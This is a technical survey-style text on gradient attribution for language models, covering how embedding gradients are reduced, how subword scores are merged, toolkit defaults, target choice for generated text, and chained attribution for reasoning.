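In the first study, the norm did better than the mean on masking in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and on agreement with people in eight. On e-SNLI with BERT, the mean did no better than random scores on masking (56.98 versus 56.05).

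Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences between them. The mean loses information when positive and negative values cancel, not when the sum is divided by the number of dimensions, which is the same for every token. For BERT, this cancellation is severe because of the input normalization described earlier. The CNN and LSTM in the study start from ordinary word embeddings without that normalization, so their results need another explanation.

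The correlation of 0.720 across languages is only slightly higher than the 0.697 that Zaman and Belinkov got from a score that uses no gradient, the L2 norm of a layer's activations for each word. That score is the same whichever output one wants to explain. A high correlation can therefore come from a property that a word shares with its translation, such as being rare, even if the prediction didn't depend on the word. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency results agree with the correlation, but the differences are small and depend on the output being explained. For the loss on the correct label instead of the top prediction, the mean had the better comprehensiveness, 0.307 to 0.298.

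For IG, the norm again did much better than the mean across languages (0.610 versus 0.188) and in agreement with people (0.633 versus 0.473). The two were nearly equal on comprehensiveness (0.310 and 0.304). With the loss as the output, the mean did better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.231 versus 0.280). These results are weak evidence for choosing the norm, since doing so gives up completeness.

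Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that determined the label and found that the best way to reduce the gradient to one score depended on the architecture. On BERT, the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 across the nine combinations of dataset and rule, compared with 0.29 to 0.59 for the dot product. On the LSTM, the dot product beat the L2 norm in seven of the nine, tied in one and lost in one. When a single token determined toxicity, for example, precision was 1.00 for the dot product and 0.37 for the L2 norm. There is little evidence for current generative models, but in Liu and colleagues' LAMBADA test on LLaMA 3.2, the gradient norm and the dot product performed almost equally well.

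The choice between L1 and L2 hardly matters. Bastings and colleagues found no notable difference on BERT, and the largest gap on the LSTM was 0.08. For the plain gradient, Zaman and Belinkov report correlations of 0.568 with "mean" and 0.566 with "L2". Their software took absolute values before averaging, so their "mean" is the L1 norm divided by d. Atanasova and colleagues' two versions of the plain gradient are also nearly identical, which suggests that they too took absolute values before averaging.

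### Why the signed mean of the gradient fails

On BERT, the signed mean of the gradient had a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 in the planted-token experiment. The following derivation, which Bastings and colleagues did not test, gives a reason to expect this failure. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, adding the same number to every entry of its input doesn't change its result. BERT's output therefore doesn't change when every entry of a word's embedding rises by the same amount, so the gradient's entries must add up to exactly zero, and their mean must be zero too.

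The same is true of GPT-2. Its skip connections carry the shifted vector forward, but every block and the final prediction layer apply LayerNorm before using it. RMSNorm, used in models such as LLaMA, doesn't subtract the mean, so the argument doesn't apply to those models.

In these LayerNorm models, the computed mean gradient would be rounding error. This error tends to be larger where the gradient is larger, but its sign is close to arbitrary, so an important token would land near the top of the ranking about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. That fits the precision of a little under one half. It also fits the results on the toxicity data, where finding all the planted tokens required going 43 to 74 places down the ranking on average, compared with one or two places for the norms.

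Zaman and Belinkov's test of guided backpropagation provides a second piece of evidence. This method alters gradients only at ReLU functions. BERT uses a different activation function, so the method should return BERT's ordinary gradient with its signs intact. Its L2 results do match those of the ordinary gradient to four digits. With the mean, its correlation across languages was 0.003, which is what random signs would produce.

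### Normalizing across the sentence

After reducing each token to one number, many researchers also rescale the scores within each text. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), for example, takes the L2 norm of each word's gradient and then normalizes over all the words to get their relative importance. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the tokens' ranking, and it makes heatmap colours easier to choose.

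Normalizing each text's scores separately makes scores from different texts no longer comparable. Suppose two words in one review have IG scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and two words in another have 0.003 and 0.004. If we divide each review's scores by their L2 norm, both reviews get 0.6 and 0.8. The highlights look the same, even though the first pair moved the output by 0.7 and the second by only 0.007.

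A word's normalized score also depends on the other words in the text. A word with a raw score of 0.4 gets 1.0 if every other word scores 0, and 0.5 if three other words also score 0.4. An average of normalized scores for "good" over a thousand reviews would therefore depend partly on how many other influential words those reviews contain. Averages and thresholds that apply to many texts should use the raw scores.

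Small differences in the formula can also change the relative sizes of the scores. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) writes the "L2 norm" as a sum of squares, without the square root. Omitting the root doesn't change the ranking, but it raises A's share of the total for A and B from 83% to 96%.

### What the toolkits do by default

Inseq (2023), a toolkit for explaining generated text, has aggregation functions that include the sum, mean, maximum, minimum and L2 norm. The default for gradient methods is the L2 norm, followed by normalization. A general comment in the code mentions summing instead, but the class for gradient methods overrides that setting. Running IG with the default settings therefore gives unsigned scores that don't add up to the change in output. To get additive scores, the user has to select the sum and turn off normalization.

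Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch models, leaves this step to the user in its text tutorial, *IMDB TorchText Interpret*. The tutorial's code sums IG's values over the embedding dimensions, which keeps the sign, and then divides by the L2 norm of the sentence's scores. The total it displays is the sum of these normalized scores. In the example above, it would show 1.4 for both reviews instead of 0.7 and 0.007, so the total can't be used to check completeness. Captum 0.7 added separate functions for large language models, introduced in *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, and it is safer to check their reduction than to assume it matches the tutorial's.

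The *Learning Interpretability Tool* (LIT), from Google's PAIR research group, offers the gradient's L2 norm and the dot product as separate methods. It shows the norm on a scale from 0 to 1 and signed scores from −1 to 1. Raw gradients have no such limits, so LIT must rescale them.

| Toolkit and method | Reduction | Sign | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseq, gradient methods | L2 norm | No | Yes |
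| Captum, IMDB tutorial | Sum | Yes | Divides by the norm of the sentence's scores |
| LIT, gradient norm | L2 norm | No | 0 to 1 |
| LIT, gradient times input | Dot product | Yes | −1 to 1 |

"Gradient times input" can thus refer to two different scores. Before rescaling, Inseq's default gives tokens A and B scores of 17 and 2, while LIT's method gives them 0 and 2. Among smaller toolkits, ferret sums IG's values and keeps the sign, while Interpreto's documentation describes its reduction only as "e.g., via norm with the embedding", which could mean more than one formula. A published heatmap is hard to interpret unless its caption gives the method, the reduction and the rescaling.

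## Scores for subword pieces, words and phrases

After this reduction each token has one score, but a word may contain several tokens. For example, "Catalonia" splits into "Catal" and "onia" in *DePass* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for language models. A score for the whole word then has to combine the scores of both tokens, and the choice of rule for combining them can change which of two words ranks higher.

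### How tokenizers cut up text

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a large sample of text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words, names and misspellings stay in pieces. Because merges depend on frequency, not meaning, a token boundary can fall in the middle of a word's root.

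A number such as 48215 is also split into several tokens, and a reader can learn little about the importance of the whole number from a score for "215". Liu and colleagues note that LLaMA 3.2 has one token for each number from 10 to 99, and they wrote their time series as two-digit numbers so that every value had a single score.

Tokenizers that start from bytes can process any script, but some scripts need more bytes per character. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. Common byte sequences get their own tokens, but a rare Chinese character can still be split into two or three tokens. None of these is a character on its own, so a heatmap can't display their scores separately.

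Merging the pieces requires knowing where each word begins. BERT's tokenizer puts two hash signs before a piece that continues a word, and many other tokenizers mark the space before a new word. These markers aren't always enough. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which studies news-bias classifiers, used extra rules to separate run-together words such as "nationalismfueled".

### Four rules for merging pieces

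Suppose a text has two words. The first has three pieces, with scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, and the second has one piece, with a score of 0.4.

| Rule | Three-piece word | One-piece word | Total | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Three-piece word |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | One-piece word |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Three-piece word |
| First piece | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Three-piece word |

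The four token scores add up to 1.0. If they come from IG, this total is the difference in output between the text and the baseline. Summing the token scores within each word only regroups the terms, so the word scores also add up to 1.0. The other rules preserve the total only by coincidence. *Explaining News Bias Detection* sums scores to preserve the total, although its scores come from SHAP, which estimates a token's average effect when added to many subsets of the other tokens.

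*Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum score among a word's pieces when it compares scores with words that people marked as important. This rule is suitable because people mark whole words, and one high-scoring piece should be enough for a match. It also puts all the methods in the comparison on the same units. But the maximum depends on how the tokenizer splits a word. If one tokenizer produces a single token with a score of 0.6 and another produces two pieces with 0.3 each, the maximum falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the sum stays at 0.6.

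The first-piece rule leaves out every token after the first. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues used it in *Inseq* to score Turkish job titles in a study of gender bias in translation. One title is "bilim insanı" (scientist, literally "science person"), so its score leaves out at least "insanı".

Some researchers apply the same rule to the output. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains the logit of the next word's first piece. In Llama-2 and Phi-2, the leading space sometimes made that piece an empty string, and in those cases the researchers used the second piece. Several words may also share a first piece. The Italian "professore" and "professoressa" (a male and a female professor) both start with "professor", so explaining that piece wouldn't explain the choice of gender. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which concerns speech-to-text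 models, adds that the probability of a sequence of pieces includes the probability of every longer word that starts with it. It corrects for this by counting only cases where the next token begins a new word or is punctuation.

The order of merging pieces and reducing embedding dimensions can also change the score. Suppose two pieces have the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Adding their norms gives 6, but taking the norm of their sum gives 0. Inseq lets users chain such steps, so papers should report the order as well as the formulas when they publish scores.

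### Long words and other languages

Sums of unsigned scores, such as gradient norms, favour words with many pieces because every piece adds to the total. Signed scores can cancel, so the bias is milder, but errors still accumulate. Suppose four pieces each have a true score of 0 and an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error of their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2, so an irrelevant long word is more likely than an irrelevant short one to rank near the top or bottom. Taking the mean reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 but also dilutes a real effect that is confined to one piece. The maximum of the four scores averages about 0.10, even though the true scores are all 0.

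For signed IG scores, summing the piece scores is the best default because it keeps the word's full share of the output. No rule for combining gradient norms has that justification, so it makes sense to check whether the top-ranked words are just the ones with the most pieces, often names and technical terms.

Scores are harder to compare between languages. If a sentence has 10 tokens in English and 25 in translation, and both versions raise the output by 0.5, the average token score is 0.05 in English and 0.02 in the translation. This difference comes from the tokenizer, not from how the model used the sentence. Summing token scores into word scores only partly solves the problem, because languages also divide meaning into words differently. The Turkish "evlerimizde" means "in our houses", so its summed score covers what English spreads over three words, and Chinese doesn't put spaces between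 words. It is fairer to compare summed scores for matching phrases, as shares of each sentence's total, than to compare tokens or words.

Merging can also hide useful detail. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) scored stems and suffixes separately. When the model labelled parts of speech, endings for number, case and tense consistently scored higher than stems. In classification, stems carried the broad meaning and suffixes shifted polarity or modality. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found a similar pattern in English when language models rated the sentiment of single words. Negative affixes, such as the "un" in "unhappy", had high scores and pushed positive or neutral roots towards a negative rating. This suggested a reason for the models' poor results on neutral words, which a single score per word would have hidden. The scores showed no clear pattern when the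 task was recognising negation. Both studies rely on heatmaps, so they don't show whether removing an affix would change the output.

### Negation and other interactions

Adding scores within a phrase fails in a different way. Let n be 1 if a text contains "not" and 0 if a mask replaces it, and let g do the same for "good". Suppose the output is

F = g − 2ng

The output is 1 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone, and −1 for "not good". IG from a baseline of (0, 0) assigns −1 to "not" and 0 to "good". The scores sum to −1, the output for the phrase, but the 0 makes "good" look irrelevant, although removing it would raise the output from −1 to 0.

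One remedy is to mask the words separately and together, and to compute

F(both) − F("not" only) − F("good" only) + F(neither)

which here is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2. This is the part of the output that appears only when both words are present. If we want just the effect of the whole phrase, masking it as a unit takes one extra run of the model.

Integrated Hessians, the method in *Explaining Explanations* (2020), measures interactions with derivatives. An IG score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply IG to it a second time and find how much of the score for "good" is due to "not". For two different tokens i and j, this gives

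Γᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · (xᵢ − bᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢⱼ(b + αβ(x − b)) (xⱼ − bⱼ) dα dβ

where Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives that link the two embeddings, and α and β are the positions on the paths of the two rounds of IG. Each token also has a term of its own, Γᵢᵢ. By completeness, a token's own term and its interactions add up to its IG score.

In the example, the second derivative is −2 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so the interaction is −0.5:

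| Word | Own term | Interaction with the other word | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The score for "good" is zero because its positive own term and negative interaction cancel. The two interaction entries total −1, half of the −2 from masking, because Integrated Hessians puts the other half into the words' own terms. A word's own term therefore doesn't measure its effect in isolation. The own term for "good" is 0.5, but the word would score 1 alone.

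*Explaining Explanations* applied the method to DistilBERT for sentiment analysis. "Painfully" might sound negative alone, but in "painfully funny" it had a large positive interaction with "funny". Several negative adjectives describing the same noun also interacted positively, which is a sign of saturation. Once one adjective has lowered the output, the next lowers it less, and the positive interaction accounts for the difference. These illustrative examples don't establish how often the computed interactions match the effects of masking pairs of words.

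The method scores pairs of tokens, so a 20-token sentence has 190 pairs to examine, and no single score describes how three words such as "not very good" work together. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the formula misses interactions that come from the kinks in the ReLUs. The problem is less severe in transformers, which also contain attention and often use smooth activation functions.

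### Sentences and the Sequence Salience tool

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) argue for scoring sentences instead of tokens in longer texts. One way is to sum the token scores in each sentence, which they consider valid only for methods whose scores add up to the output, such as IG. SHAP can also score sentences directly by removing whole sentences from the input.

They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the highest-scoring quarter of units in each text. With SHAP and BERT on IMDB reviews, the top sentences were identical for 53% of reviews, while the top tokens never were. Part of this gap arises because small selections are more likely to match by chance. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random pairs would be identical one time in 28, whereas an exact match on 50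 of 200 tokens is practically impossible. For IG, sentence scores were also more consistent in most cases. But they did worse than token scores on a second test, which checks whether scores change when random values replace some of the model's trained weights.

Zafar and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label texts that had no highlights, highlighted tokens or highlighted sentences. The crowdworkers judged the sentiment of film reviews and whether Wikipedia articles sounded promotional.

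| Texts | No highlights | Tokens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 2,150 responses | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia, 1,950 responses | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Sentence highlights gave higher accuracy than token highlights on both, but neither difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03 and 0.10, against a threshold of 0.017). The paper nevertheless describes sentence highlights as significantly better. On IMDB, people did best with no highlights. The experiment measured how well people label texts, not how well they understand what the model relied on.

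*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool, built on LIT, that lets the user split text into tokens, words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or custom segments defined with a search pattern. The user selects part of the output, and the tool scores each earlier segment by summing the scores of its tokens, using either the gradient's L2 norm or gradient times input. It then colours the segments by their scores.

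Sums of norms favour long segments here too. A 40-token sentence with 0.01 per token scores 0.40 and outranks a five-token sentence with 0.06 per token, which scores 0.30. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important, but report from informal use that this isn't a major issue, since short segments such as punctuation don't get high scores. This is weak reassurance, because a length bias would also give short segments low scores. Showing the average per token beside the sum would help.

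The main example is a prompt for recommending dishes, in which a model suggests quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. The sentence view highlights the analysis line of an earlier example in the prompt, about onion soup. The next line wrongly recommends the soup to someone who dislikes onions, and the developer corrects it. In another example, on arithmetic, removing annotations from the prompt concentrates the scores on the right numbers, but the model still gets the answer wrong, so a cleaner heatmap doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

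These examples are illustrations, not a user study. For evidence about users, Tenney and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ashtari and colleagues in which people could make sense of such scores while working on a task. That study doesn't show which unit works best or whether the tool speeds up debugging.

### Start tokens, template markers and punctuation

A start token or chat-template marker can have the highest score in a prompt even if the user never typed it. Liu and colleagues found that attention sinks distorted IG's scores in LLaMA near the zero baseline, where gradients fell roughly exponentially with token position. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. When the team took ordinary gradients of the model's confidence on a series of random numbers, some early tokens also scored high, which they again attributed to attention sinks.

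Suppose IG gives a start token 0.40 and the four words of "the movie was good" another 0.40 in total:

| Treatment | Start | "the" | "movie" | "was" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Drop | – | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Redistribute in proportion | – | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Redistribute equally | – | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

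Redistribution restores the total, but the model's computation gives no basis for assigning "good" 0.50 or 0.35. Proportional redistribution can also fail badly when scores have opposite signs. If two words score 0.30 and −0.28, sharing out another 0.40 in proportion multiplies both by 21. Dropping the markers' scores is less misleading if the caption reports the missing 0.40. A good compromise is to show the markers' total separately and leave it out of the colour scale, so that it doesn't make the words look pale.

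With IG, keeping the markers in the baseline avoids the problem because they then score 0. Gradient norms have no baseline, so they can't use this fix. A large score on a marker may also reflect a real effect, since role markers indicate to a chat model whose turn it is. Running the prompt without the marker tests this directly.

Punctuation needs more care than start tokens because it is part of the text. *Explaining News Bias Detection* strips it from the edges of words, which makes word lists cleaner. But in the Turkish study, the heatmaps for name detection highlighted apostrophes. Turkish uses an apostrophe to separate a proper name from its suffix, so removing it would have discarded evidence for the label.

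## Choosing which output to explain in generated text

Attribution scores for pieces, words and phrases all explain one number, F. The choice of F is obvious for a sentiment classifier. For generated text, the model produces a next-token distribution for each token of the answer, and F could be any number computed from these distributions. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns generated text into a number. Its method reruns the model on altered prompts, so it doesn't need gradients. A gradient method, however, has to compute F from the logits or probabilities behind the answer, because the wording itself changes in discrete steps.

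### What each target measures

For one output position, let zₐ be the logit of token a and pₐ its probability, which the softmax computes as exp(zₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The main candidates for the attribution target are:

| Target | Formula | What its scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | zₐ | The raw score of token a |
| Probability | pₐ | How likely a is, given its competitors |
| Log-probability | ln pₐ | The same, on a scale that adds up over tokens |
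| Total log-probability | Σₜ ln p(wₜ given the prompt and w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) | How likely the whole answer w₁, w₂, … is |
| Logit difference | zₐ − z_b | Why the model favours a over b |
| Entropy | −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ | How uncertain the model is |
| KL divergence | Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) | How far the whole distribution moves from p to q |

The gradient of the log-probability shows how the competing tokens affect it:

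∂ ln pₐ/∂x = ∂zₐ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x

The gradient of pₐ is the same expression multiplied by pₐ.

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which "barking" and "crying" both complete grammatically. Suppose the only candidates are "barking", "crying" and "tree", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gradient times input gives three of the prompt's words the invented scores in the first three rows. The other rows follow from them:

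| Target | "from" | "dog" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit of "crying" | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Logit of "tree" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "barking" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "barking" | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Logit of "barking" minus logit of "crying" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.09 |

"From" ranks first for the logit of "barking" but last for its log-probability, because it raises the logit of "crying" just as much. "Stop" doesn't change the logit of "barking" but makes "barking" more likely by lowering the logit of "crying". A word that raised every logit by 3 would get a logit score of 3 without changing any probability.

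The gradient of the probability pₐ is pₐ times the gradient of ln pₐ, so a plain gradient ranks tokens identically for both. With IG, pₐ changes along the path, so the rankings can differ. Both the probability and the log-probability saturate as pₐ approaches 1. With two candidates, the gradient of ln pₐ is (1 − pₐ) times the gradient of the logit difference, so at pₐ = 0.99 its gradient scores are a hundredth of those for the logit difference.

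The logit difference is the best target for questions like "why this word and not that one?". Sarti and colleagues instead use a difference in probabilities to separate the role of "dog" from grammar. In the example above, the probability difference still gives "from" a score of 0.06, because "from" makes both verbs more likely than "tree". The logit difference gives it exactly 0. The scores depend on the alternative, though. Against "tree", they would be 2, 1 and 0, so a heatmap of contrastive scores needs a caption that names the alternative.

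Contrasts don't always give informative scores. In their earlier study of translation from Turkish, Sarti and colleagues compared "she" and "he" as translations of the gender-neutral pronoun "o" for 49 occupations. The contrast in probability correlated with the share of women in each occupation (a Kendall correlation of −0.44). The contrast in the occupation word's attribution score did not correlate significantly with that share for the gradient (0.00), gradient times input (−0.01) or IG (0.17). The L2 norm may be the cause. Gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 3) have equal norms, so subtracting the norms gives 0, whereas the gradient of the contrast is (3, −3), whose norm is 4.2. It is safer to subtract the logits before computing the scores.

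### Explaining an answer token by token

To explain a fixed answer, one gives the model the prompt and the first t − 1 answer tokens, takes the log-probability of token t as F, and scores every preceding token. Repeating this for each t gives a table with one row per output token, and each row requires a separate attribution. Earlier output tokens are inputs to later predictions, so they also get columns, and this part of the table is triangular.

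The 2023 Inseq paper contains a real example. M2M-100, a translation model, turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which wrongly has "zijn" (his) for "her". The scores are norms from gradient times input:

| Output | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
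| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | – | – |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

For "zijn", the English "teacher" scores only 0.03, but "leraar", which means a male teacher, scores 0.13. When Sarti and colleagues forced the gender-neutral "leerkracht" into the translation, the pronoun became "haar" (her), and the occupation's score for the pronoun rose by 0.18. This edit gives much better evidence than the heatmap does that the model's own earlier word influenced the pronoun. A table with only the English columns would not have shown that influence.

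Inseq can score either an answer the model generates or one the user supplies. For encoder-decoder models such as M2M-100, a setting controls whether earlier output tokens get columns of scores. Sarti and colleagues warn that the model may process supplied text in unusual ways if the text is very unlike what the model would write.

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar interface. For a supplied answer, the target is the answer's total log-probability. The paper also mentions custom targets such as entropy, but Captum's class for perturbation methods accepts only log-probability or probability, and a comment in the source code lists custom targets as work to do. The gradient class uses the log-probability of each output token as a target and sums the attributions over the embedding dimensions. It then deletes the columns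 for earlier output tokens, so a user can't recover the effect of a token like "leraar" on later output.

If the user supplies no answer, Captum generates one of up to 25 tokens without sampling. The scores may then apply to a different answer from the one the user wanted to explain, so it is best to pass in that exact answer.

IG also requires choosing whether the baseline blanks the earlier output tokens. If the baseline keeps them, they score 0 and the prompt's scores add up to the change in log-probability. If it blanks them, they receive part of that change, so deleting their columns violates completeness.

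### What a sum over the answer hides

For signed scores, adding up the rows gives the scores for the total log-probability of the answer. This is convenient, but opposite effects cancel. Miglani and colleagues used sampled Shapley values, which require no gradients, to explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" of a prompt about a lawyer called Dave in Palm Coast, Florida:

| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
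|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golfing and hiking, but its summed effect is close to zero. The paper describes these values as effects on probability, but a probability can't rise by 1.08. The values make sense as changes in log-probability, where an increase of 1.08 multiplies the probability of golfing by about 2.9.

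The sum also gives more weight to tokens that the model assigned a low probability, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. In an idiom such as "think outside the box", a model may assign a low probability to "think" and a probability near 1 to "box", so the scores for the phrase mostly explain "think". An average over rows has the same problems and also dilutes isolated effects. A score of 0.8 in one row out of 50 contributes only 0.016 to the average. When the main content of an answer is in a few words, such as a name, a number or the first words of a refusal, explaining only those words is more informative.

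PECoRe, a method available in Inseq, automatically selects which output tokens to explain. It compares the next-token distributions with and without some context, such as retrieved documents, and picks the tokens for which the KL divergence is large. It then runs contrastive attribution on those tokens only. In a demonstration with a question about Hawaii, the context had little influence on the main answer. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the answer, and confirmed that the model answered correctly without the documents.

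### The three Jacobian Scopes

Sometimes no single word is the right target. When LLaMA 3.2 translated a difficult line of Dante, it spread its probability over several phrasings, and the logit of one word would have explained only one of them. Liu and colleagues designed the Jacobian Scopes partly for such cases. Let h be the model's last internal vector, just after the final normalization layer. A matrix W, with one row per vocabulary entry, turns it into logits, z = Wh. The Jacobian Jₜ = ∂h/∂xₜ contains the derivatives of every entry of h with respect to every entry of the embedding at token t. Each scope picks a direction v for h and computes

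Scoreₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

which is the length of the gradient of vᵀh with v held constant. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens.

| Scope | Direction v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The target token's row of W | The target logit |
| Fisher | u₁, the direction to which the distribution is most sensitive | The shape of the distribution |
| Temperature | h/‖h‖ | The length of h, as a measure of confidence |

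Semantic Scope is the L2 norm of the target logit's gradient under another name. The other two need more explanation.

**Fisher Scope.** Using KL divergence as the target for a whole distribution would give every input token a score of 0, however important the token was, because the gradient of KL divergence at the original input is always zero. Before any change, the two distributions are identical and their divergence is 0, which is its minimum because KL divergence can't be negative. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and the difference between their logits changes by a small amount δ, the KL divergence is about δ²/8. A change of 0.1 gives about 0.00125 and a change of 0.2 gives about four times as much, but the slope at δ = 0 is 0.

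IG escapes this because the gradient vanishes only at the end of its path. PECoRe escapes it by comparing two different prompts. Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the valley instead of its slope. For a small move δ of the embedding at token t,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJₜᵀ F Jₜδ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to changes in h, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. Curvature normally requires second derivatives of the network, but here they are multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero. Computing F requires only W and the probabilities.

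The eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of F are perpendicular directions for h, and each eigenvalue λᵢ gives the distribution's sensitivity along uᵢ. For random small moves of the embedding, the average KL divergence is proportional to

Σᵢ λᵢ‖uᵢᵀJₜ‖²

Fisher Scope keeps only the term for the largest eigenvalue. On 1,000 LAMBADA passages with the one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, that eigenvalue made up about 37% of the total, and the first ten made up about 65%. Fisher Scope therefore leaves out most of the change, although including more directions barely improved Liu and colleagues' erasure results. Its scores also have no sign and don't show which output words became more likely.

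**Temperature Scope.** If the direction of h stays fixed, making h longer multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution. With β = ‖h‖ and V the variance of the logits divided by β, weighted by the probabilities, the entropy H changes as

dH/dβ = −βV

V is positive unless all the logits are equal, so a longer h always means lower entropy. Liu and colleagues recommend this scope for number series, where LLaMA spreads its probability in a bell shape over neighbouring numbers. In one series, explaining the logit of the correct next number, 84, highlighted only the inputs that favoured 84 over about 20 plausible values.

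The link to entropy holds only while the direction of h is fixed, but changing an input word also turns h. The final normalization makes this a serious limitation. RMSNorm without its learned scaling factors gives every vector the same length, so Temperature Scope would score every token as zero, apart from the effect of ε. The actual scores are nonzero because the learned factors differ between dimensions. If an input word makes the model more confident by turning h, its score doesn't include that effect. The gradient of the entropy itself accounts for changes in both the length and direction of h and also takes one backward pass, so it explains uncertainty more directly. Inseq has offered entropy as a target since 2023, which also weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that no earlier gradient method used the full distribution.

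### Tracing a long answer back to the prompt

A model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before its final answer. Scores for the answer then fall largely on the reasoning, and a table without those columns leaves out how the prompt shaped it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, chain the scores back to the prompt with a framework called CAGE:

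1. Score every generated token against all earlier tokens, using any attribution method.
2. Replace negative scores with 0, and divide each row by its sum so that it adds up to 1.
3. Treat each score as the weight of an arrow from the earlier token to the later one.
4. Multiply the weights along each path from a prompt token to the answer, and add up the products.

Let A be the table of weights, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens. The last step is then

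C = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The term A² covers paths through one intermediate token, A³ covers paths through two, and so on. The series ends because every arrow points forward in the text. The prompt's entries in each generated token's row of C add up to 1, and for an answer of several tokens CAGE adds their rows. Another formula in the paper, read literally, covers paths with at most one intermediate token, so the matrix version is the one to implement.

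Suppose a problem has two sentences, and the model writes one line of reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning gets 0.9 of its weight from the first sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer gets 0.1 from the first sentence, 0.3 from the second and 0.6 from the reasoning, so the second sentence has the higher direct score. Chaining adds each sentence's contribution through the reasoning, which gives the first sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. In the Dutch translation, the same calculation raises the share of "teacher" in the explanation of "zijn" from 7% to 14%, mostly through "leraar" and "verliest".

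### How far to trust the chains

Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction rather than a description of the model's internal computation, and it makes strong assumptions. Removing negative scores hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Rescaling gives every row the same total, so a comma the model would have written anyway passes on as much influence as a decisive number.

Multiplying scores along a path also ignores that the model chooses a token between one step and the next. If a prompt word raises the probability of "7" from 0.90 to 0.99, the model will usually write "7" either way, and the next step receives the same embedding. CAGE still counts the word as influencing everything that depends on "7".

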